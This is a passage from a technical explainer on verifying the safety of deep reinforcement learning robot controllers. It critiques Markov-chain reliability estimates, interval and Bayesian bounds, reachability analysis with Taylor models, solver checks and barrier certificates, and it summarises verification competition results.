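y = 0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99(0.30x + 0.68y).

The first term in each equation covers a mission that ends on the current step. From B, such a mission ends well only 98 percent of the time, because the robot may crash on that step. Collecting terms gives 0.0595x = 0.01 + 0.0495y and 0.3268y = 0.0098 + 0.297x, so x = 0.791 and y = 0.749.

Safety is therefore about 79.1 percent. Robustness equals y, about 74.9 percent, because in a Markov chain what happens after B does not depend on how the robot got there. The robot has a 2 percent chance of crashing at each step at B, and the risk accumulates because an average mission includes about ten such steps. If the crash probability is halved to 0.01 and the probability of staying at B becomes 0.69, safety rises to about 88.1 percent and robustness to 85.7 percent. With the original probabilities and missions twice as long,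 safety falls to 65.2 percent. If the chain is right, an engineer can calculate such effects in seconds without running another mission.

The result also depends on how missions are assumed to end. A constant probability of ending produces many short missions and a few very long ones. If every mission lasted exactly 100 steps, the same risk levels would give a lower safety of 76.7 percent, because the higher safety of the short missions would no longer outweigh the lower safety of the long ones. The average length L should be the length missions would have on average without crashes. In this example, crashes reduce the actual average to 79 steps, and using 79 for L would give a safety of 82.8 percent, which is too high.

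After the first few steps in the example, each step multiplies the probability that the robot has not yet crashed by about 0.9973. *EigenSafe* (2025) addresses the same long-run decline for robots with continuous states, and aims to score a state, an action or a whole policy by how its safety probability changes over a long horizon.

### When the average is infinite

The printed formula for resilience is flawed. By the usual convention, which Dong and colleagues adopt, the total R[◊ done] is infinite for any mission that never reaches "done". In the example, 20.9 percent of missions crash, so the average over all missions is also infinite, and resilience becomes infinity divided by infinity. The formula for detection has the same problem, because 17 percent of missions never become critical. Dong and colleagues plot finite values, so they presumably calculated something other than the printed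 formulas.

The calculation can be repaired by averaging over successful missions only, because the paper describes resilience as the expected deviation "in a successful mission". To do this, one multiplies each transition probability by the chance of success from the state it leads to and divides by the chance of success from the state it leaves. For example, the probability of moving from N to B with the mission still running changes from 0.0495 to 0.0495 × 0.749 / 0.791, or about 0.0469. In the adjusted chain, a successful mission lasts 78.8 steps on average, with 9.9 of them at B. If B has a deviation of 1, resilience is 1 − 9.9/78.8, or about 87.5 percent.

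The other two properties, detection and recovery, need similar treatment. Missions that become critical do so after 16.8 steps on average, which gives a detection score of 78.7 percent. After first becoming critical, the robot returns to N during the mission in 90.9 percent of cases, taking 3.1 steps on average when it does. Dong and colleagues left recovery out of their experiments because PRISM and Storm could not calculate expected totals for properties nested this way, but for a chain this small the calculation takes a few lines by hand.

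Counting only successful missions has a side effect, which becomes visible when the crash probability at B changes and the probability of staying at B makes up the difference:

| Crash probability per step at B | Safety | Robustness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88.1% | 85.7% | 86.8% |
| 0.02 | 79.1% | 74.9% | 87.5% |
| 0.04 | 66.6% | 59.8% | 88.6% |

The robot's resilience looks better the more often it crashes, because missions with long spells at B are the most likely to crash and the average excludes missions that crash.

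### The Turtlebot experiments

Dong and colleagues applied the method to the wheeled robot, a Turtlebot3 Waffle Pi. They trained it in a simulated maze and ran physical tests in a laboratory with fixed and moving objects. They first varied the number of sampled missions up to 500 and found that the results were stable from about 300, so they used that number throughout.

Stable results are weaker evidence than they may seem, because one more mission can change an average over 300 missions by at most a third of a percentage point. The curve therefore flattens however far it is from the truth. If 79 percent of 300 independent missions end safely, a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 74 to 84 percent. Dong and colleagues cite a published method for calculating such intervals for a model checker's results, but did not use it. Their 2022 slides, *EnnCore*, list building accurate chains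 from fewer samples as an open difficulty.

Dong and colleagues also measured the properties during the first 300 training episodes. The values fluctuated widely at first and then settled. Training stabilized resilience and detection but did not improve them, which they attribute to the lack of any training objective for these properties.

Finally, they raised the spread of the sensor noise, σ, from 0.1 to 2.0 for a well-trained policy. Safety and robustness fell roughly in line with the share of successful missions. Detection rose, which its definition makes likely because a robot with worse readings gets into trouble sooner. Resilience also seemed to rise.

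Dong and colleagues give two possible reasons for the rise in resilience. More noise may produce more risky routes from which the robot recovers easily, or the worst routes may end in crashes, which the measure leaves out. The table above shows that leaving out crashes can raise resilience even if the robot drives no better. Publishing the deviation of the crashed missions as well would help to tell the two explanations apart. Dong and colleagues interpret the opposite trends as conflicts between properties that may call for trade-offs in training. No trade-off is needed if resilience rises only because crashed missions are left out and detection rises only because danger comes sooner.

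### What distance leaves out

The Markov assumption is doubtful here because the levels depend on distance alone and ignore speed and heading, so the present level alone may not determine the risk. A robot 80 centimetres from a wall is at B₃ whether it is driving alongside the wall or straight at it. A robot that entered B₃ one step ago is probably still approaching something, while one that has been there for twenty steps is probably following a wall. The chain assigns both the same probability of crashing on the next step.

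An analyst can check for this with the data already collected, by splitting the counts for B₃ by the preceding level. If the crash frequencies differ by more than chance would explain, distance alone is not enough to describe the risk.

If the analyst counts the end of a mission as a transition like any other, the chain's basic safety figure always equals the share of recorded missions that ended without a crash, whether or not the Markov assumption holds. This is because every arrival at a level in the recorded missions is matched by a departure from it, and the estimated chain preserves this balance exactly. For the conditions that the analyst tested, the chain therefore adds nothing to a simple count of crashes. Dong and colleagues use one probability of ending for all levels, so their figure can differ slightly from this share.

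Unlike the count, the chain can be used to predict what happens on longer missions or after an improvement at one risk level. These predictions depend on the Markov assumption. Suppose the missions were recorded in a maze where robots at B₃ were usually heading for an obstacle. In a building with long corridors, robots would spend much more time at B₃, mostly following walls safely. A chain based on the maze missions would predict far too many crashes in that building.

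Finer states can make the Markov assumption more plausible, but they leave less data for each estimate. Four distance levels, three speeds and four headings make 48 states and 2,304 possible transitions, compared with 25 transitions in the original chain. Three hundred missions of 100 steps give 30,000 steps, or 625 per state on average, but far fewer in rare and dangerous states such as driving fast towards a nearby wall.

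The scores also depend on where the boundaries between the levels are set. In a corridor 4 metres wide, the robot is never more than 2 metres from a wall, so it can never be at N, however well it drives. Its resilience would be poor and it would never count as recovered, so the scores would reflect the building more than the policy. Marzari and colleagues point out more generally that to interpret the guarantee an abstraction gives, one has to know which aspects of the robot's behaviour it preserves.

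### Crashes that nobody has seen

A transition that never occurs in the recorded missions gets an estimated probability of zero. For a reliable robot, that transition may well be the crash. Suppose the probability of a crash in the worked example is only 1 in 10,000 for each step at B, and the probability of staying at B is raised by the difference. The robot then crashes about once in 720 missions. A series of 300 test missions has about a two-in-three chance of containing no crash. If it contains none, the model checker calculates safety as 100 percent, which is correct for the estimated chain even though the robot can crash.

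Bayesian estimation avoids the zero by starting from a prior, an assumption about the probabilities before any data arrive. In the simplest form, the analyst adds a small number α to every count. Suppose the robot took 25,000 steps from N, of which 1,250 led to B, and 4,000 steps from B, of which 1,200 led back to N and none to a crash. With α = 1, the estimated crash probability from B is 1 in 4,003 and safety is 99.3 percent. With α = 0.1, safety is 99.9 percent. The same data therefore give risk estimates that differ about tenfold. A Bayesian estimate of a rare event needs a defensible prior, for instance one based on the record of similar robots. Dong and colleagues note that their chain can also use such outside knowledge, including the results of traditional hazard analysis.

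An analyst who prefers not to choose a prior can replace each estimate with an interval. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, set out the standard recipe. Each transition gets a confidence interval from its counts, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is exact for proportions. If the analyst accepts a 5 percent risk of error overall, this risk has to be divided among all the possible transitions. A state that the robot never visited gets the interval from 0 to 1 for every transition. The model checker then finds the worst case by repeatedly calculating

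V(s) = min over p of Σ p(s′) V(s′),

where V(s) is the guaranteed probability of success from state s, and p may be any set of transition probabilities that respects the intervals.

The example has three risk levels and so nine possible transitions, each with a permitted error of γ = 0.05/9. If no crash occurs in n steps from a given level, the upper end of the interval for the crash probability is 1 − (γ/2)^(1/n). This is about 0.15 percent for a step from B and 0.024 percent for a step from N. With the other transitions also at their worst permitted values, safety is at least about 96 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The true value is 99.9 percent, so the bound is conservative. Part of the gap comes from allowing a crash directly from N. If the robot cannot cover 3 metres in one step, and nothing can approach it that fast, the analyst may rule out this transition, which raises the bound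 to about 97.8 percent.

Schnitzer and colleagues obtain tighter bounds when several transitions depend on the same unknown quantity. In their example, a Mars rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels, and the chance of successful communication at each position is a known mixture of the two channels' reliabilities. Data from every position therefore help to narrow the estimates of both reliabilities. The same approach could tighten the bounds for a wheeled robot if, for example, one probability of wheel slip applied at every risk level, but analysts would have to justify that assumption.

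Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, compared single estimates with intervals in programs that monitor a running system and estimate its risk of an accident. The systems were simulated benchmarks, not DRL policies, but the problem of learning a Markov model from recorded runs is the same. In a benchmark where one robot observes another, single estimates understated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, mostly by small amounts, while intervals almost never understated it. But in a benchmark that Skurka and colleagues built to contain very rarely visited regions, single estimates sometimes rated a high risk as low.

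Intervals do not help if the model lacks an important variable. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some state variables, the model was no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth. In a simple board game, even the interval model then understated the risk for a significant number of sequences. For the wheeled robot, intervals would account for a shortage of recorded crashes but not for the missing speed and heading.

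If a transition's probability interval runs from zero to a positive value, the transition may or may not exist. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that checking complicated properties then resembles solving a game against an opponent and needs special methods. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that simple properties, such as the probability of reaching a given state, do not need these methods. Safety is one of these simple properties, so the worst-case calculation above works without them.

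### Upper bounds from the network itself

Counting recorded missions treats the policy as a black box. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) analyse the trained network directly, using a method called MOSAIC. MOSAIC gives an upper bound on the probability of failure that holds for every starting state in a region, including untested ones.

The method needs an exact model of the physics, E(s, a), which gives the next state when the robot takes action a in state s. It also needs a fault model. In the experiments, each action had a 20 percent chance of being carried out twice. For one starting state, the probability F of failing within k steps follows from a simple recursion. F is 1 if the state is already a failure, and 0 if it is not and no steps remain. In all other cases,

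F_k(s) = Σ P(s, s′) F_{k−1}(s′).

A region contains infinitely many starting states, so MOSAIC groups them into boxes. For a pole that the controller has to balance, one box might hold all angles between 1 and 2 degrees together with a range of speeds. The analysis then proceeds in four steps:

1. For each box, the program calculates limits on the network's outputs and checks whether the policy takes the same action everywhere inside. If the limits leave this open, it halves the box and tries again.
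2. It calculates where the physics and the possible faults can take each piece, and encloses all the resulting states in a new box.
3. It repeats this for k steps. A box that consists of several pieces has several possible continuations, so the result is a Markov decision process and not a chain.
4. A model checker finds the continuations with the highest probability of failure.

The program always encloses every possible state and assumes the worst continuation, so its answer can be too high but never too low for the given physics and faults. Dividing the boxes further brings the answer closer to the true value.

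However, the analysis covers only a very short horizon. Bacci and Parker analysed a pendulum, whose state has two variables, and a pole balanced on a moving cart, whose state has four. On a desktop computer they reached a horizon of seven time steps, which took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The pendulum's model had up to about 225,000 states. For a walking robot that makes fifty decisions a second, seven time steps last 0.14 seconds.

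A bound can also be far too high because the analysis is coarse, so a high bound does not necessarily mean that the policy is dangerous. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extended the approach to policies that choose among actions at random, using intervals for the probability of each action. One policy had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. When the analysis used rectangles to represent sets of states, the upper bound on the policy's probability of failure was 63 percent, because large rectangles had absorbed most of the other states the policy visited and overlapped the unsafe region. When the program stopped merging new rectangles into old ones, the bound fell to 0.6 percent, but the analysis took 91 minutes instead of 30. With octagons, which fit the sets of states more closely, the bound for the same policy was zero.

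Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, make the policy easier to analyse by dividing the state space into cells before training. The policy learns one decision rule for each cell, so the verification program does not have to work out how the network behaves within a cell, and it can reuse cells as the analysis proceeds. Yang and colleagues report tighter bounds over longer horizons than the best earlier method. However, engineers must train the policy this way from the start, so they cannot use the method to assess a policy that already controls a robot.

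No boxes are necessary if the environment has a finite number of states and its transition probabilities are already specified. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes how the tool COOL-MC builds the chain in this case. Starting from the initial state, COOL-MC queries the policy for its action in each state the robot can reach and adds only the states that can follow that action. Storm then calculates probabilities on the complete chain. The chain includes any crash that is possible in the model, however rare, whereas a count of recorded missions may miss it. The result still depends on the specified model, and nobody has an exact model for a robot among people and moving obstacles.

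Engineers can also use a Markov model to design protection around a policy without analysing its network. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, consider a car with a learned controller and a simpler rule-based one. If a sensor reading arrives late, a switch hands control to the simpler one. Switching early protects against acting on old information but gives up the learned controller's smoother and more efficient driving. Su and colleagues model the switch with its clocks, convert the model into a Markov decision process, and search for the waiting times that give the best driving while meeting the safety requirements.

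## Proving that no unsafe state can be reached

A Markov model gives the probability of a crash, whereas a safety proof shows that no crash can happen from a chosen set of starting states, usually within a chosen time. Simulation alone cannot prove this, because each run covers one starting state and even a small region contains infinitely many.

The most direct kind of proof computes the reachable set, meaning all the states the robot could be in after some time, given the possible starting states. A program does this in a loop:

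1. It encloses the possible starting states in a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each variable.
2. It pushes the box through the network, which gives limits on the action.
3. It pushes the states and actions through the equations of motion for one time step, and encloses the result in a new box.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the end of the chosen period.

Bacci and Parker's MOSAIC works with boxes of this kind too, but attaches probabilities to them.

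If no box touches an unsafe state, every start in the set is safe, including those nobody tested. A box that touches a wall may be a false alarm, because the boxes can be too large, as in MOSAIC. A robot can hit an obstacle between two decisions, so tools for continuous motion also enclose the states in between.

### Why the boxes swell

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall, and its policy is a network with a single neuron. At a distance of x metres it drives at

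v = 0.5 · max(0, x − 1)

metres per second, so it slows down as it approaches and never gets closer than 1 metre. The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), one of the most common building blocks of neural networks. The robot decides every half second, so its next distance is x′ = x − 0.5v. At the start, it is somewhere between 1.9 and 2.1 metres from the wall.

With plain intervals, the first step goes as follows. The speed lies between 0.45 and 0.55 metres per second, so the robot covers between 0.225 and 0.275 metres. The smallest possible new distance is then 1.9 − 0.275 = 1.625, and the largest is 2.1 − 0.225 = 1.875. The interval has grown from 0.20 to 0.25 metres, and it keeps growing:

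| Time (s) | Plain intervals (m) | Width | True set (m) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.900 to 2.100 | 0.20 | 1.900 to 2.100 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.625 to 1.875 | 0.25 | 1.675 to 1.825 | 0.15 |
| 1.0 | 1.406 to 1.719 | 0.31 | 1.506 to 1.619 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 1.227 to 1.617 | 0.39 | 1.380 to 1.464 | 0.08 |
| 2.0 | 1.072 to 1.561 | 0.49 | 1.285 to 1.348 | 0.06 |

The error comes from the subtraction, which combined the nearest starting point with the highest speed to get 1.625. Only a robot at 2.1 metres drives that fast, and a robot at 1.9 metres drives at 0.45 metres per second. Interval arithmetic keeps the limits of each quantity but discards the link between distance and speed, which is the feedback that makes this policy safe.

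One step after the end of the table, the lower limit falls to 0.93 metres, so the program can no longer rule out that the robot comes closer than 1 metre. After six seconds, the interval includes a collision. The attempted proof fails even though the policy is safe.

Boxes also fit badly when the robot turns. If a square set of states rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 41 percent wider than the square, and the program includes the empty corners in its calculation of the next step.

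One remedy is to split the starting box and analyse the pieces separately. Using ten pieces reduces the width after four steps from 0.49 to about 0.11 metres. But splitting each of a drone's twelve state variables into ten would produce a trillion pieces.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model keeps the connection that intervals lose. It stores each quantity as a polynomial in the original uncertainty, plus an interval, called the remainder, for whatever the polynomial misses. In the example, the starting distance is 2 + 0.1e, where e is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The speed is then 0.5 + 0.05e, and the next distance is

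(2 + 0.1e) − 0.5(0.5 + 0.05e) = 1.75 + 0.075e.

The same e appears in both terms, so part of the uncertainty cancels. After four steps the distance is about 1.316 + 0.032e, which describes the true set exactly.

Real equations of motion contain products and curved functions, and the remainder then comes into play. Let p be a polynomial and I a remainder. Two Taylor models combine by the rules

(p₁, I₁) + (p₂, I₂) = (p₁ + p₂, I₁ + I₂)

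(p₁, I₁) × (p₂, I₂) = (p₁p₂ − r, I₁I₂ + Int(p₁)I₂ + Int(p₂)I₁ + Int(r)).

Here Int(p) is the range of values that p can take, and r collects the terms whose powers are too high to keep.

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, multiply the Taylor model 1 − 0.5e², with a remainder of ±0.1, by e + 0.1e⁴, with a remainder of ±0.2. Keeping powers up to the fourth gives e − 0.5e³ + 0.1e⁴ (the paper omits the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1). The discarded term, 0.05e⁶, adds at most 0.05 to the remainder. The other three parts of the remainder add 0.02, 0.2 and 0.11, for a total of ±0.38. Because every multiplication adds to the remainder, Taylor models also widen eventually, but much later than boxes do.

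No polynomial can match the ReLU exactly, because the ReLU has a kink at zero. POLAR, an existing tool for computing reachable sets, replaces the function with a Bernstein polynomial, a smooth curve formed from a weighted mixture of the function's values at evenly spaced points. For inputs between −1 and 1, the degree-two polynomial is (y + 1)²/4. Its error is largest at the kink, where it gives 0.25 instead of 0, so adding a remainder of ±0.25 gives bounds that contain the ReLU over the whole range.

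For higher degrees, the program measures the error at m points across the input range from a to b, takes the largest, and adds (b − a)/m to cover the gaps between the points. This is enough because neither the ReLU nor its polynomial has a slope steeper than 1.

### Docking an underwater robot

Dong and Zhao's team, which shares members with the team that built the wheeled robot's Markov chain, applied these ideas to a BlueROV2. This small underwater vehicle uses a DRL policy to steer itself into a docking cage in a water tank. Because its position readings are uncertain, the team starts the analysis from a box around the observed state and checks whether the reachable set overlaps the cage's frame.

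The researchers made POLAR faster by treating each ReLU according to the range [a, b] of its input:

- If b ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If a ≥ 0, the output is exactly the input.
- If the range includes values on both sides of 0, the program uses the Bernstein polynomial.

The first two cases need no sampling and add no error. In the wall example, the ReLU's input, x − 1, stays positive, so this rule gives the exact answer, whereas the original method would add a small, unnecessary remainder at every step. Most neurons in the docking policy were inactive. The average computing time over 500 samples on one processor core fell from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds, and the bounds became tighter. Dong and colleagues ran both versions in the same Python environment, so the speedup may differ for other implementations, and it will differ for networks whose neurons often switch on and off.

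The original POLAR's bounds became loose after about 50 steps, so the team updated the state interval at each step. The guarantee these results provide depends on what the new interval contains, which the paper does not specify.

If the new interval encloses the whole previous reachable set, the chain of intervals still bounds every trajectory, and only the connections that the polynomials had preserved are lost. If the new interval is a box around the latest observed or simulated position, each calculation covers only a single step from that position. Suppose every step magnifies position errors by 10 percent. A robot that starts 5 centimetres off its nominal route can then be 34 centimetres off after 20 steps. An analysis that resets the margin to 5 centimetres at every step would never calculate an error above 5.5 centimetres, so it could classify a collision course as safe.

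The evidence is mixed on whether the analysis carries errors forward from one step to the next. For some difficult starting positions, the published pictures show a reachable region that grows rapidly as errors accumulate, which would not happen if the analysis started afresh at each step. For the real robot, however, the display shows only the region the vehicle can reach with its next move. A monitor that can stop the vehicle in time can use this region, but showing that each next move is safe does not prove that the whole journey from an initial box is safe.

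To avoid crashing the vehicle into the cage, the researchers used data from the tank to build a virtual environment, and ran the real robot only from starting positions the analysis had classed as safe. The successful docking is consistent with the analysis, but it cannot show how many of the rejected starting positions were dangerous.

### From local proofs to a probability of failure

A proof covers one box of starting states, and an operator wants a figure for all of them. Dong and colleagues obtain one by weighting the local results with the operational profile. They divide the starting states into cells Cᵢ and calculate

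Σ G(Cᵢ) · (1 − Pr(safe from Cᵢ)),

where G(Cᵢ) is the weight of the cell in the profile. A verifier that answers only yes or no contributes a probability of 1 for a proved cell and 0 for any other.

The paper calls this sum "reliability", but it is a probability of failure, so it rises as the policy gets worse. The discussion of the results uses the word in its ordinary sense, attributing "low reliability" to a reward that favoured speed over safety. Anyone who takes a figure from the paper therefore has to check which meaning applies.

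Suppose the vehicle starts in front of the cage on 70 percent of its missions, off to one side on 25 percent, and right beside the frame on 5 percent. The program proves that all starting positions in front are safe, as are four fifths of those to the side (by probability), but it can't prove this for any beside the frame. The probability of failure is then at most 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.05, or 10 percent. At another site, where the vehicle starts beside the frame on 20 percent of missions and in front on 55 percent, the limit is 25 percent. Only the weights change between sites, so the proofs are easier to reuse than a single crash rate.

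This limit holds when the cells cover all possible starts and the program checks each one completely. Dong and colleagues checked 500 starting states because covering the whole space would have taken too much computation. Their total is therefore an estimate with sampling error, even when each local result is a proof. The total also uses each cell's central point to represent the whole cell, so any part of the cell outside the checked box remains unproved.

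As expected, the method gave a more pessimistic figure than random simulation, because it counts a box as unsafe if any part of its enlarged reachable set touches the cage. With the original POLAR, almost every box looked unsafe, and the team left those results out. Loose bounds therefore make the final figure more pessimistic, because safe starts are counted as failures.

### Checking the network with a solver

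Another method examines the network's decisions without analysing the system's motion. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a forbidden output, and a solver searches the set for an input that produces that output. It returns either such an input or a proof that none exists.

The ReLU makes this possible because it is linear on each side of its kink. For the robot facing the wall, one might want to rule out speeds above 0.6 metres per second at distances x from 1.9 to 2.1 metres. The solver checks two cases. If x is below 1, it is outside the range being checked. If x is at least 1, the speed is 0.5(x − 1), which exceeds 0.6 only when x is above 2.2, also outside the range. Neither case allows a violation, so the property holds.

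Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 32 ReLUs has up to 2³², more than four billion. Solvers are practical only because they can discard most of these cases in large groups.

In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used this method to choose among 780 policies for a Turtlebot 3. The robot had seven laser beams, spaced 30 degrees apart with a range of one metre, and received the direction and distance of its target. Each network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons and chose between moving forward, turning left and turning right. The researchers trained 260 policies with each of three standard DRL algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO). They kept only policies that had succeeded in at least 96 percent of training attempts, so the policies had similar success rates.

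Three of the properties concerned collisions. The robot must not move forward when it has room to turn and an obstacle is straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The other three concerned endless turning on the spot, either alternating between left and right or making full circles in one direction. The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per column, for which the solver found a violation.

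| Property violated | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives into an obstacle ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Drives into an obstacle to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Drives into an obstacle to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Turns left and right for ever | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Circles left for ever | 56 | 5 | 26 |
| Circles right for ever | 56 | 120 | 30 |

Of the policies, 752 violated at least one collision property, and 778 violated at least one of the six properties. The remaining two were both trained with PPO. To choose between them, Amir and colleagues used the solver again to find how close an obstacle ahead could be before each policy would no longer move forward. One policy needed twice as much space as the other and would take longer routes.

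Endless turning involves several decisions in a row, so to check for it the researchers had to link successive inputs. The robot has no map, but they could do this without modelling the room because the robot turns by 30 degrees, which is also the angle between its beams. After a right turn, each obstacle therefore appears one beam further to the left at the same distance, and only one of the seven readings is new. If the robot turns left and then right, it is back where it started, and a deterministic policy will repeat the pair of moves indefinitely.

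The running time rose steeply with the number of decisions. Checks of one decision usually took seconds, and checks of two usually took minutes. A full circle takes twelve decisions, so one query contains twelve copies of the network and 384 ReLUs. These checks usually ran for hours, and about 29 percent of them gave no answer, nearly all because they reached the twelve-hour limit.

A policy can succeed in 96 percent of its training attempts and still fail such a basic test because the solver considers every combination of readings that the property allows, however rare. One bad combination is enough to rule out a policy, even if the robot would seldom meet it in a given building. Amir and colleagues reproduced several violations on the physical robot, so such failures can occur in practice, but the number of violations does not translate into a crash rate.

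Passing verification does not fully guarantee safety either, because the collision properties assume that a beam hits every obstacle. At one metre, neighbouring beams are about 52 centimetres apart, so a chair leg can easily stand between them undetected.

The solver found 2,126 collision violations, while a gradient-based search, which takes less computation, found 1,421. The search repeatedly changes the input in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. Someone who relied on it alone would have wrongly judged many of these policies safe.

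The study also compared policies saved at different stages of the same training run. In 21 cases with DDQN, ten with Reinforce and one with PPO, a policy avoided endless circling at one stage but no longer did so after more training. A proof applies to one set of weights, so even a little further training requires a new proof.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

Reachable sets and multi-step queries become harder as the period grows. Certificates avoid this by replacing the whole journey with a condition on a single step. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state s so that

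- B(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state,
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state,
- B(s′) ≤ 0 whenever B(s) ≤ 0, where s′ is the next state under the policy.

A robot that starts at or below zero can then never cross to the unsafe side, however long it runs.

For the robot facing the wall, with every distance below 1 metre counted as unsafe, B(x) = 1 − x works. It is negative at the start and positive in the unsafe region. If the distance x is at least 1, the next distance is 1 + 0.75(x − 1), which is also at least 1. This proves that the robot never enters the unsafe region, which plain intervals could not prove even for three seconds.

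A Lyapunov function shows that the robot settles at its goal. It is zero at the goal, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. Here V(x) = (x − 1)² works for any start beyond 1 metre, because each step multiplies it by 0.5625. For starts closer than 1 metre, the robot stands still, so V does not fall and proves nothing. A Lyapunov certificate therefore always comes with a region in which it applies.

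Nobody can guess such a function for a realistic robot, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Training alone doesn't guarantee that this network meets the required conditions, so a verifier has to check them at every state in the region. Any counterexample it finds can be used for further training.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes two sets of problems of this type. In one, called cersyve, a single network combines the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion, so standard tools can check them over the entire bounded state space. The tasks have two to six state variables. Three tools settled all twelve problems, proving six certificates valid and finding counterexamples to the other six, so trained certificates cannot be relied on without this check.

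The other set concerns a Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables. To keep the problem simple for the tools, the set's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. A successful proof therefore applies only to the approximation. Engineers still have to bound the network's error before the result applies to the original equations, let alone to a real drone.

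### How large a controller the tools can handle

Two annual competitions show what is feasible. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on the full closed loop, meaning the network together with the equations of motion. Some of the controllers were trained by DRL and others by imitating an existing controller. The training method makes little difference to the tools, which receive only the trained network.

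None of the twelve benchmarks has a controller with more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest physical models have twelve state variables. One of these models is a drone that has to climb to a given height and stay there, with a controller that makes 50 decisions over five seconds. The tool CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the drone does this. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the box of possible starting states into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only for a box a hundred times narrower in each of the six uncertain dimensions. The tools differ so much that one tool's failure gives little information about the controller.

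Verification is harder when a controller makes decisions frequently. In a benchmark with a pole balanced on a cart, the controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, as the controllers of many walking robots do, so checking the required ten seconds means checking 500 decisions. Most tools could not analyse this benchmark. CORA could analyse it only after the starting range of each variable was reduced to 40 percent of its original size, which leaves less than 3 percent of the volume of the original set of starting states.

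The safety of a DRL policy for docking one spacecraft with another has not been fully proved. The problem has only four state variables, but the policy has 512 hidden neurons, and the spacecraft must respect a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulated runs looked stable, but within the 40 seconds CORA's reachable set grew too large to prove safety. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the curved shape of the speed limit. JuliaReach proved the property for half the range of starting speeds, so the policy may well be safe for the rest.

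Engineers can make a policy easier to prove safe by changing how they train it. A navigation benchmark included two policies, one trained by ordinary DRL and the other by a variant that uses whole sets of uncertain states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to prove the first policy safe and 2.3 seconds to prove the second. JuliaReach could prove only the second. All twelve benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and JuliaReach had become up to three and a half times faster on some of them, but the set of solved problems had hardly changed. A team that intends to seek a proof may therefore gain more from choosing its training method early than from waiting for faster tools.

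Tools can handle far larger networks if the question concerns a single decision. The largest network in the VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though most of the benchmarks are not robot controllers. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It also settled 38 of 60 problems chosen to be hard, which came from classifiers trained to resist small changes in the image. The field is also growing quickly. The main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

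Verification tools also contain errors. Eight of the 13 entrants in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One program did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, and the winner did so once. The published count does not separate false proofs of safety from other mistakes, and only false proofs would mislead an engineer into trusting an unsafe policy. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors recorded, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

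Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds every result, so a property proved to hold by a tiny margin can fail on the robot. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to produce proofs that can be checked separately, so that an engineer would no longer have to trust the tool that found the proof.

### Proofs need a model

Every closed-loop proof in this section holds only for the equations used to model the system. Dong and colleagues say their method is limited by its need for a complete model of the vehicle and its surroundings, and by the computation that larger problems require. If the water pushes the vehicle harder than it does in the model, the vehicle can leave the computed reachable set. Engineers can allow for this by adding a bounded error to the equations, but the reachable set then grows faster, and they have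 to justify the bound.

A safety proof also depends on how the model represents the timing of the controller's decisions. In the ARCH competition, three tools proved that a pendulum controller trained by imitation meets its specification, while the fourth, immrax, found a violation. The three tools assume that the controller holds each command until its next decision, whereas immrax assumes that it reacts continuously, so both results can be correct for their respective models.

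Cameras pose the greatest difficulty. An interval such as "between 1.9 and 2.1 metres" describes uncertainty about a position or a speed well. The obvious equivalent for an image, letting every pixel vary independently within a small range, describes the uncertainty poorly. It includes vast numbers of images that no camera would take, and excludes those the camera would take if the robot moved slightly to one side, because that movement changes many pixels by a lot.

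One way around this is to calculate how each pixel changes as the camera moves. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a detailed three-dimensional scan to do this for networks that recognise objects in a room. The movements it covers are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or back, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, both of which are smaller than the movements caused by the vibration of a robot's own motors.

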